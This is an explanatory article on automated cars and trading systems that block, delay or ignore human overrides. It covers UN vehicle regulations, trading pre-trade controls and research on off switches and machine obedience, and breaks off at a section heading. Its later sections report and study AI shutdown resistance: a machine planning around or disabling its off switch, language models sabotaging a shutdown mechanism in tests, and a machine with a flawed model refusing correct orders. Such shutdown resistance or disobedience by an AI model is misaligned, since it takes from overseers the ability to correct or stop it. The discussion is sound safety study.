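# When self-driving cars and trading systems refuse human overrides

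## What does it mean for a machine to reject a human override?

Some automated vehicles and trading systems block, delay or ignore instructions from the people who use them. Engineers design them to do this, usually to stop instructions that would break a safety rule or exceed a risk limit, and the law requires it for some systems. Examples include features in family cars, the software of driverless taxis, checks on the orders an individual trader types, and the computers of stock exchanges.

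In a simple case, a driver facing a wall means to brake but floors the accelerator. A car with pedal-error control may barely move. UN Regulation No. 175 (2024), which governs these systems, entered into force on 23 June 2025. It covers only automatic cars, which account for seven in eight pedal mix-ups in the British crash data cited in UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'*. *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, a page on the electric-car site EVKX, describes how the systems work. A controller takes in the car's speed, gear, pedal position, steering angle and distance to the nearest obstacle. If the combination looks hazardous, the car may warn the driver, cut the power, brake, or hold itself still. Some systems detect walls better than others, so not every car would avoid the crash.

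A trading system does the equivalent when a trader who wants to buy 5,000 shares types 5,000,000. The firm's software compares the order with a maximum size and blocks it before it reaches the exchange. *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, an article of the rules made under the European Union's 2014 markets directive, requires investment firms to run this check. The trader cannot simply resubmit a blocked order. The firm may send it only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

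An override is a human input meant to take priority over what an automated system is doing or is about to do. The system refuses an override when, by design, it blocks, weakens or delays the input, or does not carry it out. The driver and the trader both made a slip, so strictly neither set out to override anything. The term fits better when the driver then presses harder or the trader, sure of the number, tries again. The software often cannot tell a slip from a deliberate decision because it receives only a pedal position or a quantity.

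Regulators sometimes use "override" more narrowly. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their own lane and speed on motorway-type roads, defines an override as an input to a driving control that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system stays on. A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides it, but braking switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel.

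A machine can reject an override without wanting to keep control. The order-size check compares the size of an order with a limit that people at the firm chose. A driverless car's behavior is harder to understand because its response to an instruction depends on how its software interprets the street, but its makers still decided in advance which inputs take priority.

### How much of the driving the machine does

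The engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary for cars and sorts driving features into six levels. A revision is in preparation, according to a project page of the same title from DIN, the German standards body.

| Level | Who drives | Who copes when the system cannot go on | What happens if a person asks for control |
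|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | The person already has it |
| 1 | The person, with help on either steering or speed | The person | The system lets go at once |
| 2 | The system steers and sets the speed; the person watches the road | The person | The system lets go at once |
| 3 | The system, under set conditions | The person, when the system asks | The system lets go at once |
| 4 | The system, under set conditions | The system | The system may delay |
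| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | The system may delay |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, without a person watching the road. Pedal-error control falls outside this scale because it intervenes only for a moment, so a car can refuse its driver's input without driving itself.

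For overrides, the important difference is between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the human is the backup, so they must be able to take the controls. They may notice something the system does not monitor; SAE International gives the example of a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system is its own backup. When the trip cannot or should not continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. It may do this by pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the lane. Because the system does not need a human backup, the car's makers can prevent a passenger from taking the wheel, and they may do so to reduce crashes.

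The levels describe designs and have no legal force, and the law does not follow them exactly. A lane-keeping system that returns control when the driver asks for it seems to fit Level 3, where the person should get control immediately. But the United Nations regulation allows such a system to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger of collision has passed, and to suppress driver input that would cause a crash.

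### How an order reaches the market

Whoever controls a car's wheels controls the car, but an order to buy or sell shares passes through several computers in turn, and any of them can stop it.

An order starts with a client or with the firm's own trader, who enters it into the firm's trading system. If the order is large, an algorithm usually splits it into small pieces and releases them over minutes or hours to avoid moving the price. Each piece goes through pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches a market. The exchange then runs its own checks and places the pieces that pass in the order book, its list of open offers to buy and sell. A matching program pairs each piece with an offer from the other side. Until then, the trader can ask to cancel. Afterwards, the trade is complete and involves another party, and as a rule only the exchange can undo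 it.

The position of a check along this path matters a good deal. Suppose the mistaken order for 5,000,000 shares goes to an algorithm that splits it into 5,000 orders of 1,000. A size limit applied to each smaller order will pass all of them. This is probably part of why *Pre-trade controls on order entry* also requires firms to count how often a trading strategy has run and to block orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system shuts off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

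### Who tries to intervene

A Level 4 vehicle may have no driver to override the automated driving system (ADS), only passengers, who have no part in operating the vehicle. Someone may be watching remotely, and SAE International distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time and has authority to overrule the ADS. A remote assistant only supplies information or advice, such as that an object in the road is an empty bag, while the ADS keeps driving.

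Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities with the help of remote staff. Its *Advice, not control* describes their input as advice that the system "can decide to use or reject". About 70 of these staff are on duty at any time, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

A police officer has legal authority to direct traffic, but SAE International does not count an officer who does so as any kind of driver. If an officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, the announcement is one more thing for the car to sense, like a flash of headlamps from another motorist. Whether the car acts on it depends on whether its software recognises it as a police instruction.

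The ranks are clearer in markets. The trader enters orders and can cancel them. The risk manager sets the trader's limits and has a say when the firm wants to override a block on an order. A client can instruct the firm but trades through its systems and within its limits. The exchange comes last and can reject orders from any of them. Who places the order also matters, because under the European rules a firm must automatically block even a sensible order from a trader who lacks permission to trade that instrument.

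### Five situations that look alike

"The car wouldn't let me" and "the system ignored the trader" can describe quite different events, and news reports often run them together.

The plainest kind of rejection is refusal by design, in which the input arrives and the system is working, but a rule stops the input from taking effect. Both opening examples are of this kind. But a maker's assurance that its system refuses bad instructions is weaker evidence than a recorded refusal. Senator Markey's office, which began questioning seven American operators of driverless vehicles in February 2026, reported that all seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. It added that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

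A machine may also delay an override until it is safe. This meets the definition of a refusal, although the person eventually gets what they asked for. SAE International gives two examples at Level 4. A car halfway round a tight bend may release the steering gradually, as the driver's movements show that he or she is back in charge. A car travelling at speed in a close convoy, with gaps too small for human reactions, may steer itself out of the convoy before handing over control. On the road, a few seconds' delay usually does the driver little harm. In a fast market, it can amount to a block because the price the trader wanted is no longer available.

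Sometimes there is no working control. A driverless vehicle may have no steering wheel or pedals, or have ones that do nothing in normal operation. A passenger who presses a disconnected pedal has not been refused, because no system received the input. A client whose broker's algorithm has no pause button is in much the same position. Someone chose to omit or disable the control, but that choice applies to every situation, whereas a system that refuses an override would have accepted it in different circumstances.

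At the scene, breakdowns and lost connections can be the hardest cases to tell from refusal. If an ADS loses both its main and backup power, a separate function of the vehicle may stop it wherever it is. To a bystander, that looks the same as a working system stopping in its lane to reach a minimal risk condition. Likewise, a trader may click "cancel" while the connection to the exchange is down and then see the order execute, even though no rule was applied to the request. Telling a failure from a refusal often requires the logs, which the company usually holds.

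Last, the human may respond too slowly to affect the outcome. Under the United Nations lane-keeping rules, a car that issues a transition demand (a request for the driver to take over) and gets no response starts bringing itself to a stop, ordinarily no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the top speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The driver can still take over while the car is stopping, so the machine has not refused an override. The delay is a greater problem when the human is far from the car. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay between car and remote staff as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the reply takes as long to come back, a car at 50 km/h travels about four or seven metres respectively, not counting the time staff need to think. Remote staff can still give advice about a blocked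 street, but they can't respond in time when a child runs into the road.

### "Stop" and "do this"

These systems generally accept an instruction to stop far more readily than an instruction to take some other action. Under SAE International's scheme, a user of a Level 4 vehicle who asks for a minimal risk condition gets one, but a user who asks for the controls may have to wait or may never get them. A vehicle with no steering wheel can still have an emergency stop lever. The passenger can use it to make the car stop, but the automated driving system chooses where, on the shoulder if there is one and otherwise in the car's path.

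The United Nations regulation also gives drivers more power to slow the car than to speed it up. Pressing the brake harder than the system does must override the system's control of speed. The regulation allows but does not require the accelerator to override it, and only if the system still meets the regulation's other requirements. Similarly, The Star reported that at Waymo, only a team in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

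For safety purposes, "give me the wheel" is closer to "do this" than to "stop". The person is telling the system to quit, but the car keeps moving, and the person now controls its steering and speed. This would explain why a Level 4 system may delay handing over control and yet honour a request to pull over.

Trading rules show a similar preference for stopping. A blocked order stays blocked unless it is verified and authorised. Firms also have kill functionality, which can cancel all or some of their unexecuted orders at once and is the closest market equivalent of the emergency lever. However, *Pre-trade controls on order entry* requires a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to an order book, and both new orders and cancellations count towards it. The firm's own software could therefore block a trader who tries to withdraw thousands of orders one at a time.

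## Why would a designer let the machine refuse?

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey unsafe commands. If a handler tells the dog to cross while a car is coming, the dog stays put, even though the handler is in charge of the walk. The refusal makes sense because the dog can see the car and the handler can't. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) takes the dog as a model for machines that work alongside people.

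Car designers face a similar problem when a driver misreads the road. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, points out that an assistance system needs enough authority to deal with the wrong actions a misreading can cause. Advocates of human-centred automation usually hold that "the human must have final authority over the automation." Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, reply that whether this is correct depends on the context, which is largely a matter of how likely the human is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

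### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a human gives an instruction and the machine's software classes it as a mistake. Let q be the chance that the human is right, given that the two disagree. If the machine obeys and the human was wrong, the loss is A. If the machine refuses and the human was right, the loss is B. On average, obeying costs (1 − q) × A and refusing costs q × B. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

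q < A / (A + B).

Only the ratio of A to B matters, so the units can be anything.

In the earlier example, a driver facing a wall floors the accelerator. If the press was a mistake and the car obeys, it hits the wall, so we set A at 100. If the driver did want to creep forward and the car refuses, the driver loses a few seconds and some patience, so we set B at 5. The threshold is 100/105, so the car should refuse unless the driver is at least about 95% likely to be right.

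A request to stop reverses which mistake does more harm. Stopping for no reason wastes a little time (A = 5), while driving on when the passenger has seen a real danger could kill someone (B = 100). The threshold drops to 5/105, or about 5%, so the car should stop even if nineteen out of twenty such requests are needless. This probably explains most of why automated systems accept a stop much more readily than other instructions.

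These numbers are invented, and stopping can itself cause serious harm. A train may hit a car that stops on a level crossing. If A for a stop request is also 100, the threshold rises to 50%. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives examples from older industries: an abrupt halt at a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and halting one train affects others across the network. A designer can make the machine refuse some stop requests, but making stops safer is often better. A car that pulls onto the shoulder instead of braking where it is has a lower A, so it can obey more requests.

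Someone has to choose A and B, and other people often bear the losses. When a car refuses its driver's override, the driver is inconvenienced, while much of the benefit may go to pedestrians. When a trading system blocks a trader, the trader loses a possible profit and the firm avoids a possible loss. The formula can't determine how much one person's delay should count against another's injury.

A machine may also be able to ask for confirmation before it refuses. Suppose a firm's software flags 100 unusual orders, of which the trader meant 20 and mistyped 80. If blocking an intended order is as bad as executing a mistyped one, the software should block them all. But if it first asks the trader to confirm each order, and the trader catches nine slips in ten, 8 mistyped and 20 intended orders remain. The trader is then right about 71% of the confirmed orders, so the software should let them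 through. This only works if the trader reads the question and there is time to ask it. A car driving at 130 km/h hardly has time to ask, though a parked one does.

### How often is the human right in a disagreement?

The human's overall accuracy can be a very poor estimate of q, the chance that the human is right when they disagree with the machine. Suppose each decision has two possible answers, the machine is right 99% of the time, the human is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions, the machine makes 10 errors, and the human is right in 9 of those cases. The machine is right in the other 990, and the human is wrong in 99 of those. They disagree 108 times, and the human is right in 9 of the disagreements, or about 8%.

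However, supervisors usually watch the machine and step in when something looks wrong, rather than making their own separate decision at every moment. Suppose a supervisor catches half of the same machine's errors and interferes wrongly in 0.1% of its correct moments. In 100,000 moments, the machine makes 1,000 errors and the supervisor catches 500. The supervisor also interferes wrongly in 99 of the 99,000 correct moments. So 500 of the 599 interventions, or about 83%, are right, even though the supervisor misses half of the errors.

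The car should refuse the accelerator press and honour the stop request whether q is 8% or 83%, because both figures lie between the two earlier thresholds. For q to exceed the 95% threshold for the accelerator press, the supervisor would have to interfere no more than about once in every 4,000 moments when the car is correct.

A supervisor's interventions become less reliable as the machine improves. If the machine is right 99.9% of the time, it makes only 100 errors in 100,000 moments. The same supervisor catches 50 of them and still interferes wrongly about 100 times, so q falls to about 33%. The supervisor is as good as before but has fewer errors to catch. A designer might reasonably take some authority away from people as the machine gets better, although on these numbers a stop that does little harm would still be worth obeying.

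Perez describes two weaknesses in human supervisors: automation bias, in which they defer to a machine that is wrong, and algorithm aversion, in which they override a machine that is right. Automation bias lowers the share of errors that supervisors catch, and algorithm aversion makes them intervene needlessly more often. Their attention also fades when a process rarely requires them to act. Zerilli et al. note that researchers have long recognised the danger of operators handing responsibility to machines and then failing to notice when the machines fail.

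The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful too. Fog can mislead a camera and a driver at the same moment, which makes the driver less useful as a check. It is also hard to measure q once a machine starts refusing. If a car ignores an accelerator press, nobody can be certain what would have happened if it had obeyed. A trading firm can at least look up what the price did afterwards.

### The off-switch game

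The decision rule applies once a disagreement has arisen. Before then, a designer must decide whether to give the human a veto at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice with a simple model. A machine can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it has only an uncertain estimate of what that is.

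Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for a human who never errs, the human will allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once, because the human knows whether the action is good and the machine doesn't.

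Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine's estimate allows that the action could be either good or bad. A machine that aims at the human's benefit, and treats the human's decision as evidence about that benefit, therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone without being separately programmed to value it.

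If the human makes the wrong call with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once when e is below 0.4. This agrees with the decision rule. Either mistake lowers the payoff by 10 here, so the threshold for q is 50%, and at e = 0.4 exactly half of the human's vetoes are right.

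A more confident machine gains less by waiting. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if the human's error rate, e, is below 5%. When gains and losses are equal, as here, the human's error rate must be lower than the machine's chance of being wrong for waiting to be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

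A fixed error rate is crude, since people are more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study a human who errs mostly in unimportant cases. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × R − |μ| × C.

C is the probability that the human reverses the machine's best guess. R measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value. If the switch went off at random, R would be zero and waiting could only lose value. Waiting is worth more when the machine's estimate is more uncertain and when the human's choice depends more on the facts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, on the grounds that the bell curve and this model of error are typically unrealistic.

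Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that programming a machine to be very uncertain, in order to make it safe, also makes it less useful. A machine that is unsure of everything can't pick out useful actions, and the problem gets worse as the number of actions to choose from grows. They also acknowledge that their model treats the human as the machine's only source of information about the goal. If there were another source, the machine's best plan might be to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.

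### What if the machine has the wrong idea of what people want?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that machines should sometimes disobey. They think a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is driving too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual mode. In their model, a human gives an order in each round. The machine uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then takes the best action according to that estimate, even if the human ordered a different one.

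A machine can do better than its orders only if it sometimes disobeys them. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one, and eventually does better unless the human always gives the best possible order. The worse the human's orders, the more the machine can improve on them in the long run, although poor orders also make it slower to learn what the human wants.

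The result depends on the machine having a correct model, and Milli and colleagues also test what happens when the model is wrong. In their simulations, the human cares about ten features of each action. When the machine's model leaves out some of these features, the machine disobeys more than it should and can do worse than if it had followed every order. When the model includes irrelevant features, the machine obeys more than it needs to but still does better than if it had followed every order.

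A car can refuse a reasonable order because its model of the owner's preferences is missing a feature. Suppose the software assumes that its owner values only some mix of speed and comfort. She tells the car to take a slower, bumpier road because the main road passes the house of someone she is avoiding. No mix of speed and comfort makes the slower road the best choice, so the car treats her order as a mistake and won't follow it, however often she repeats it.

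Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the machine obeys its first orders, ten in their simulation, while checking how often they fit its model. If they often don't fit, the model is probably missing something, and the machine goes on obeying. For now, they advise building machines that err on the side of obedience.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this doesn't go far enough. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to serve a human's goals while learning what they are from the human's behaviour. Carey gives an example in which the machine's software may contain an ordinary programming error. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a minus sign in the wrong place, so the software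 scores the −50 outcome as 54. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because the software scores it above the safe action either way. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative.

An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty software will rate continuing above stopping whatever it learns about the human's wishes. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and step in if needed. A sound machine obeys and earns 1. A faulty one heads for the risky outcome, but the human stops it, and the result is 0. With a 90% chance that the machine is sound, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the arrangement is worth having again.

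The safeguard Milli and colleagues proposed can fail in a similar way. If a machine's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, the human's orders will look perfectly predictable. The machine then passes the check, stops deferring, and carries out the bad action from then on.

This affects the decision rule, which needs an estimate of q. If the machine estimates q from its own model, the error that made the human reach for the switch may also distort the estimate. A car that has failed to detect a cyclist has nothing in its model to explain the passenger's shout of "stop", so it will put q close to zero and drive on, even though the passenger is right. For stop requests, it is safer for the designer to decide the response in advance than to have the machine work it out on the road.

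Carey recommends putting shutdown in a small, simple module whose code people can verify, and which works even if the rest of the system has large errors. The same reasoning supports some refusals, such as a limit on order size, which is also small and simple and works even when the trading model upstream is badly wrong. So Carey's argument is mainly against refusals that depend on a complicated model of what the human wants.

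Carey shows that a machine capable of planning around its off switch may avoid situations where anyone could use it. An order-size check can't do this because it doesn't plan, but more capable systems might. Perez reports an experiment in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, though he notes that such tests are stylised and don't show how common the behaviour is.

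Carey's example also assumes that stopping does no harm, which is false for a car on a level crossing. A machine that always obeys a stop command must be able to identify who gave the command. Perez describes a software agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Should people have the last word even when they are less accurate?

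Some arguments for human authority don't depend on humans being right more often than machines. The most developed came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners called for "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for such control and begins to apply them to self-driving cars.

They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change to match if either were different. Good results alone aren't enough. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but only by detecting snow in the background. A car that brakes at the right moments because of a similar coincidence wouldn't be under control either.

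The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This condition can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. The programmers may know the system's limits but assume that its operators will deal with them, while the operators accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

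This theory doesn't particularly favour the driver, because the reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require an automated car to follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. A car that refuses to break a speed limit could therefore be under meaningful human control. Conversely, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has little control, even though they are "in the loop".

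The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't specify whose reasons count. The car should obey an override if the driver's reasons count, but perhaps not if the legislator's do, so the theory doesn't settle when the car should refuse. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the concept of meaningful human control is still vague and contested in law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under such control and still pursue bad goals.

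Even so, tracing has a practical consequence for machines that refuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft with automatic collision avoidance, which pilots defer to by default in split-second emergencies but can override. Before flying, pilots should find out whether the system will let them do what they may have to do, and designers shouldn't make this unduly difficult. By the same logic, a driver ought to be able to find out before a trip, rather than halfway across a junction, which instructions the car will refuse.

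*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) holds that users are responsible for a system's outputs and so must be able to take full control of the system. This is persuasive if users do carry the responsibility, but if the maker takes it on, the same reasoning favours the maker's rules. Giving people an override for the sake of appearances can also leave them as what Perez, borrowing the term, calls a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame without having control, which is roughly the position of a driver with half a second to use an override.

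A competent adult may refuse medical treatment that every doctor recommends, even if the refusal is a mistake. A passenger who asks to get out of a driverless taxi has a similar claim. The car may be perfectly safe, but the passenger has withdrawn consent to the ride, so q hardly matters. The car still has to find a reasonable place to stop.

Consent gives much weaker support to someone who wants the car to go faster, because other people on the road haven't agreed to the extra risk. Similarly, traders mostly risk money that belongs to their firm or its clients. Consent can even support a refusal. People sometimes give a friend their car keys before they start drinking, and expect the friend to refuse if they ask for the keys back. A driver who knowingly buys a car with pedal-error control, or a firm that sets its own trading limits, has done something similar. But the argument doesn't extend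 to a passenger, or to a second owner whom nobody told about the control.

### Situations the designer did not foresee

The remaining argument does concern accuracy, but in situations the designer did not foresee rather than on average. A designer estimates q, A and B only for the situations that come to mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a machine that knew exactly what the human wanted might lack some key fact, and so choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous.

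In a situation unlike any the machine has handled before, the human can be right in most disagreements. Suppose the machine's accuracy falls from 99% to 60%, while the human is still right 90% of the time. In 100 decisions, the machine is wrong in 40, and the human is right in 36 of those. The machine is right in the other 60, and the human is wrong in 6 of those. The human is therefore right in 36 of 42 disagreements, or about 86%, compared with 8% when the machine was 99% accurate.

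That alone wouldn't justify obeying the accelerator press, for which the threshold was 95%. But the harm from wrongly refusing the driver may have changed too. Suppose the obstacle in front of the car is a flimsy barrier and there is a fire behind the car. Refusing a driver who is right would then be as harmful as a crash, so B rises to 100, the threshold falls to 50%, and the car should go. A controller that receives only the distance to the barrier can't account for this.

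Humans can also do badly in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has watched a machine work flawlessly for a year may be out of practice and badly frightened when it fails. If the human's accuracy also drops to 60%, q is only 50%. So a designer can't assume that the person will correct the failure, or that the machine will detect that it can't handle the situation.

One response is to make surprises rarer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lanes. Another is to let people override the refusal in a way that is hard to do by accident, such as by taking a second, deliberate action after the first attempt fails. Some mistakes will still get through, and a panicking driver may repeat the wrong action, but the driver with a fire behind them will have a chance to escape.

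## When does a car refuse its own driver?

The designer of a car that sometimes refuses its driver must decide which inputs it should refuse and when. For cars that keep their own lane and speed on motorway-type roads, United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets separate rules for each control. Its 01 series of amendments has been in force since January 2023.

### Taking over from a car that drives itself

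Turning the steering wheel overrides the system's steering only if the driver applies enough force for long enough. Without this threshold, a knee knocking against the wheel could send the car out of its lane. The regulation gives no figures, but it requires the threshold to vary with the driver's attentiveness, among other things. The car estimates attentiveness from the driver's gaze or head movements. Presumably a driver watching the road needs less force than one watching a film, but the manufacturer sets the values and must justify them to the organisation that tests the car for approval.

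The driver's braking takes priority when the driver brakes harder than the system does. It also takes priority when the driver is holding the car at a standstill, so a stopped car won't set off again while the driver's foot is on the brake.

When a driver overrides the system with the accelerator, the car must still meet the rest of the regulation, including the requirement to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The driver therefore can't cancel emergency braking with the accelerator alone while the system is on.

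Pressing either pedal firmly or switching on the indicator also triggers a transition demand, so a driver who only wants to go a little faster is asked to take over all of the driving.

The system also has an off switch, which must stay visible while the system is active. The switch may require a double or long press to prevent accidental deactivation, and the car must make sure that the driver is steering at that moment, for example by checking for hands on the wheel. If the driver presses the switch without holding the wheel, the system may stay on. This refusal is easy to defend, because obeying would leave a moving car with nobody steering it.

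### Inputs that would cause a crash

As an exception to all of these rules, the system may weaken or suppress a driver's input from any control if it detects that the input has created an imminent risk of collision. A risk is imminent if the car could not avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s², which is firm braking but well below a car's maximum.

A car braking at a steady rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and a braking rate of 5 m/s², that is 16.7²/10, or about 28 m, so a collision with a stationary obstacle is imminent at 25 m but not yet at 40 m. The table gives this distance for other speeds, along with the distance for braking at 0.9 g (8.8 m/s²), roughly the hardest a good car can brake on a dry road. The table leaves out the fraction of a second that brakes take to build up force.

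| Speed | Collision becomes imminent at | Hardest braking still avoids it at |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m | 4 m |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 16 m |
| 100 km/h | 77 m | 44 m |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 74 m |

At 60 km/h, then, there is a stretch of about 12 m in which the regulation treats a collision as imminent although the car can still stop. Suppressing an input does the most good in this stretch. If the obstacle is moving in the same direction at a steady speed, the calculation uses the difference between the two speeds. A car doing 130 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h is closing at 50 km/h, so the collision becomes imminent when the gap is about 19 m.

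A driver who presses the accelerator at 60 km/h, 40 m from a stopped lorry, hasn't yet created an imminent collision. But even at a steady speed, the car would take only about 0.7 seconds to come within 28 m of the lorry, its stopping distance at 60 km/h. If the car accelerates, it reaches the limit sooner, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the driver instead steers into a vehicle alongside, braking wouldn't prevent contact, so the car may resist as soon as it detects where the driver is heading.

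The exception depends on how the system classifies the driver's action. Suppose a driver swerves towards a van in the next lane to avoid someone climbing out of a broken-down car. If the sensors have detected the van but not the person, the car may resist the swerve, because it can detect only the collision that the swerve would cause. The regulation has no test for whether a driver has chosen the lesser of two crashes, as this one has.

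The exception's wording also covers the brake. A maker could in principle let the car soften a needless emergency stop in front of a tailgating lorry. But the definition fits that case badly, because it depends on whether braking would avoid the collision, and here braking would cause it.

The exception is also optional. Under the regulation, the car "may" reduce or suppress the driver's input, so two approved cars can respond differently to the same turn of the wheel.

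### Switching off in the middle of an emergency

During an emergency manoeuvre, the car is allowed to delay switching off its self-driving system, whether the driver uses the switch or takes hold of the wheel and uses the pedals. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, so the car can delay even during a hard stop that the driver considers unnecessary.

The delay in switching off is normally short. A car braking at 0.9 g stops in 1.9 seconds from 60 km/h and in 4.1 seconds from 130 km/h. The delay also doesn't justify ignoring everything the driver does. Steering towards an empty lane creates no collision risk, so the regulation gives no grounds for suppressing it. The car could follow the driver's steering while continuing to brake by itself.

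The maker may set different rules for overriding the self-driving system and switching it off after a severe failure of the car or the system. The maker must declare these rules, and the testing organisation assesses whether they return control to the driver safely.

According to the regulation's introduction, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time." Taken literally, that is untrue of a car that suppresses the driver's steering or delays switching the system off. In practice the numbered provisions take precedence, because a car is approved for meeting paragraphs 5 to 9, which don't include the introduction. The paragraph on suppression also begins by setting aside the paragraphs on steering, braking and accelerating, so the exception was evidently deliberate.

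Most drivers would not understand "override" to mean the opportunity to try, or control that arrives within a few seconds, though the introduction could be defended on either reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control suggests that drivers ought to be able to learn before a trip which instructions the car will refuse. If so, telling them in the introduction that they can override everything is a poor place to start. It also makes the car's recording of suppressed inputs more important, since a driver who believes that the wheel always works will find it hard to explain a crash in which it didn't.

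Some automation remains after a driver takes over. The regulation forbids the car to switch from automated driving to a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed, but it also forbids turning off emergency braking or stability control along with the lane-keeping system. A different set of rules about who has priority then applies.

### Assistance systems usually give way

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers Level 2 systems, which leave the driver to watch the road. It requires the system to help "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time." It defines an override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes, using the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission.

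The two regulations measure danger the same way, with a threshold of 5 m/s², but differ over who is driving. A lane-keeping system under No. 157 does the driving and must not cause a foreseeable, preventable collision, so requiring it to carry out an input that causes one would make little sense. Under No. 171 the driver remains responsible throughout. UNECE accepts that when the driver initiates a manoeuvre, the system will help carry it out without ensuring that it complies with traffic rules.

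An override is supposed to show that the driver has taken charge, but the car gives way so readily that an inattentive driver can override it. In the crash behind the 2025 Benavides verdict against Tesla, the driver wasn't watching the road but was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. UNECE recognises that drivers supervise less as a system gets better, and requires the car to check that they have their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road or both. It also acknowledges that such monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered. If the driver ignores the warnings and does nothing, the system brings the car to a stop. But it gives way to a driver who overrides it, even though that driver may be no more attentive.

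Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works on a similar assumption in many cars. The system brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted, but a firm press on the accelerator cancels the braking. Designers assume that a driver who accelerates against the brakes has noticed what is happening and wants to go on anyway, perhaps to clear a level crossing or because they can see that the "obstacle" is a metal plate in the road. In the earlier decision rule, a deliberate action after the car has braked raises q, the chance that the human is right.

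But a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake produces exactly the same signal. Automatic braking will probably startle such a driver into pressing harder, which would cancel the braking.

### No off switch in America

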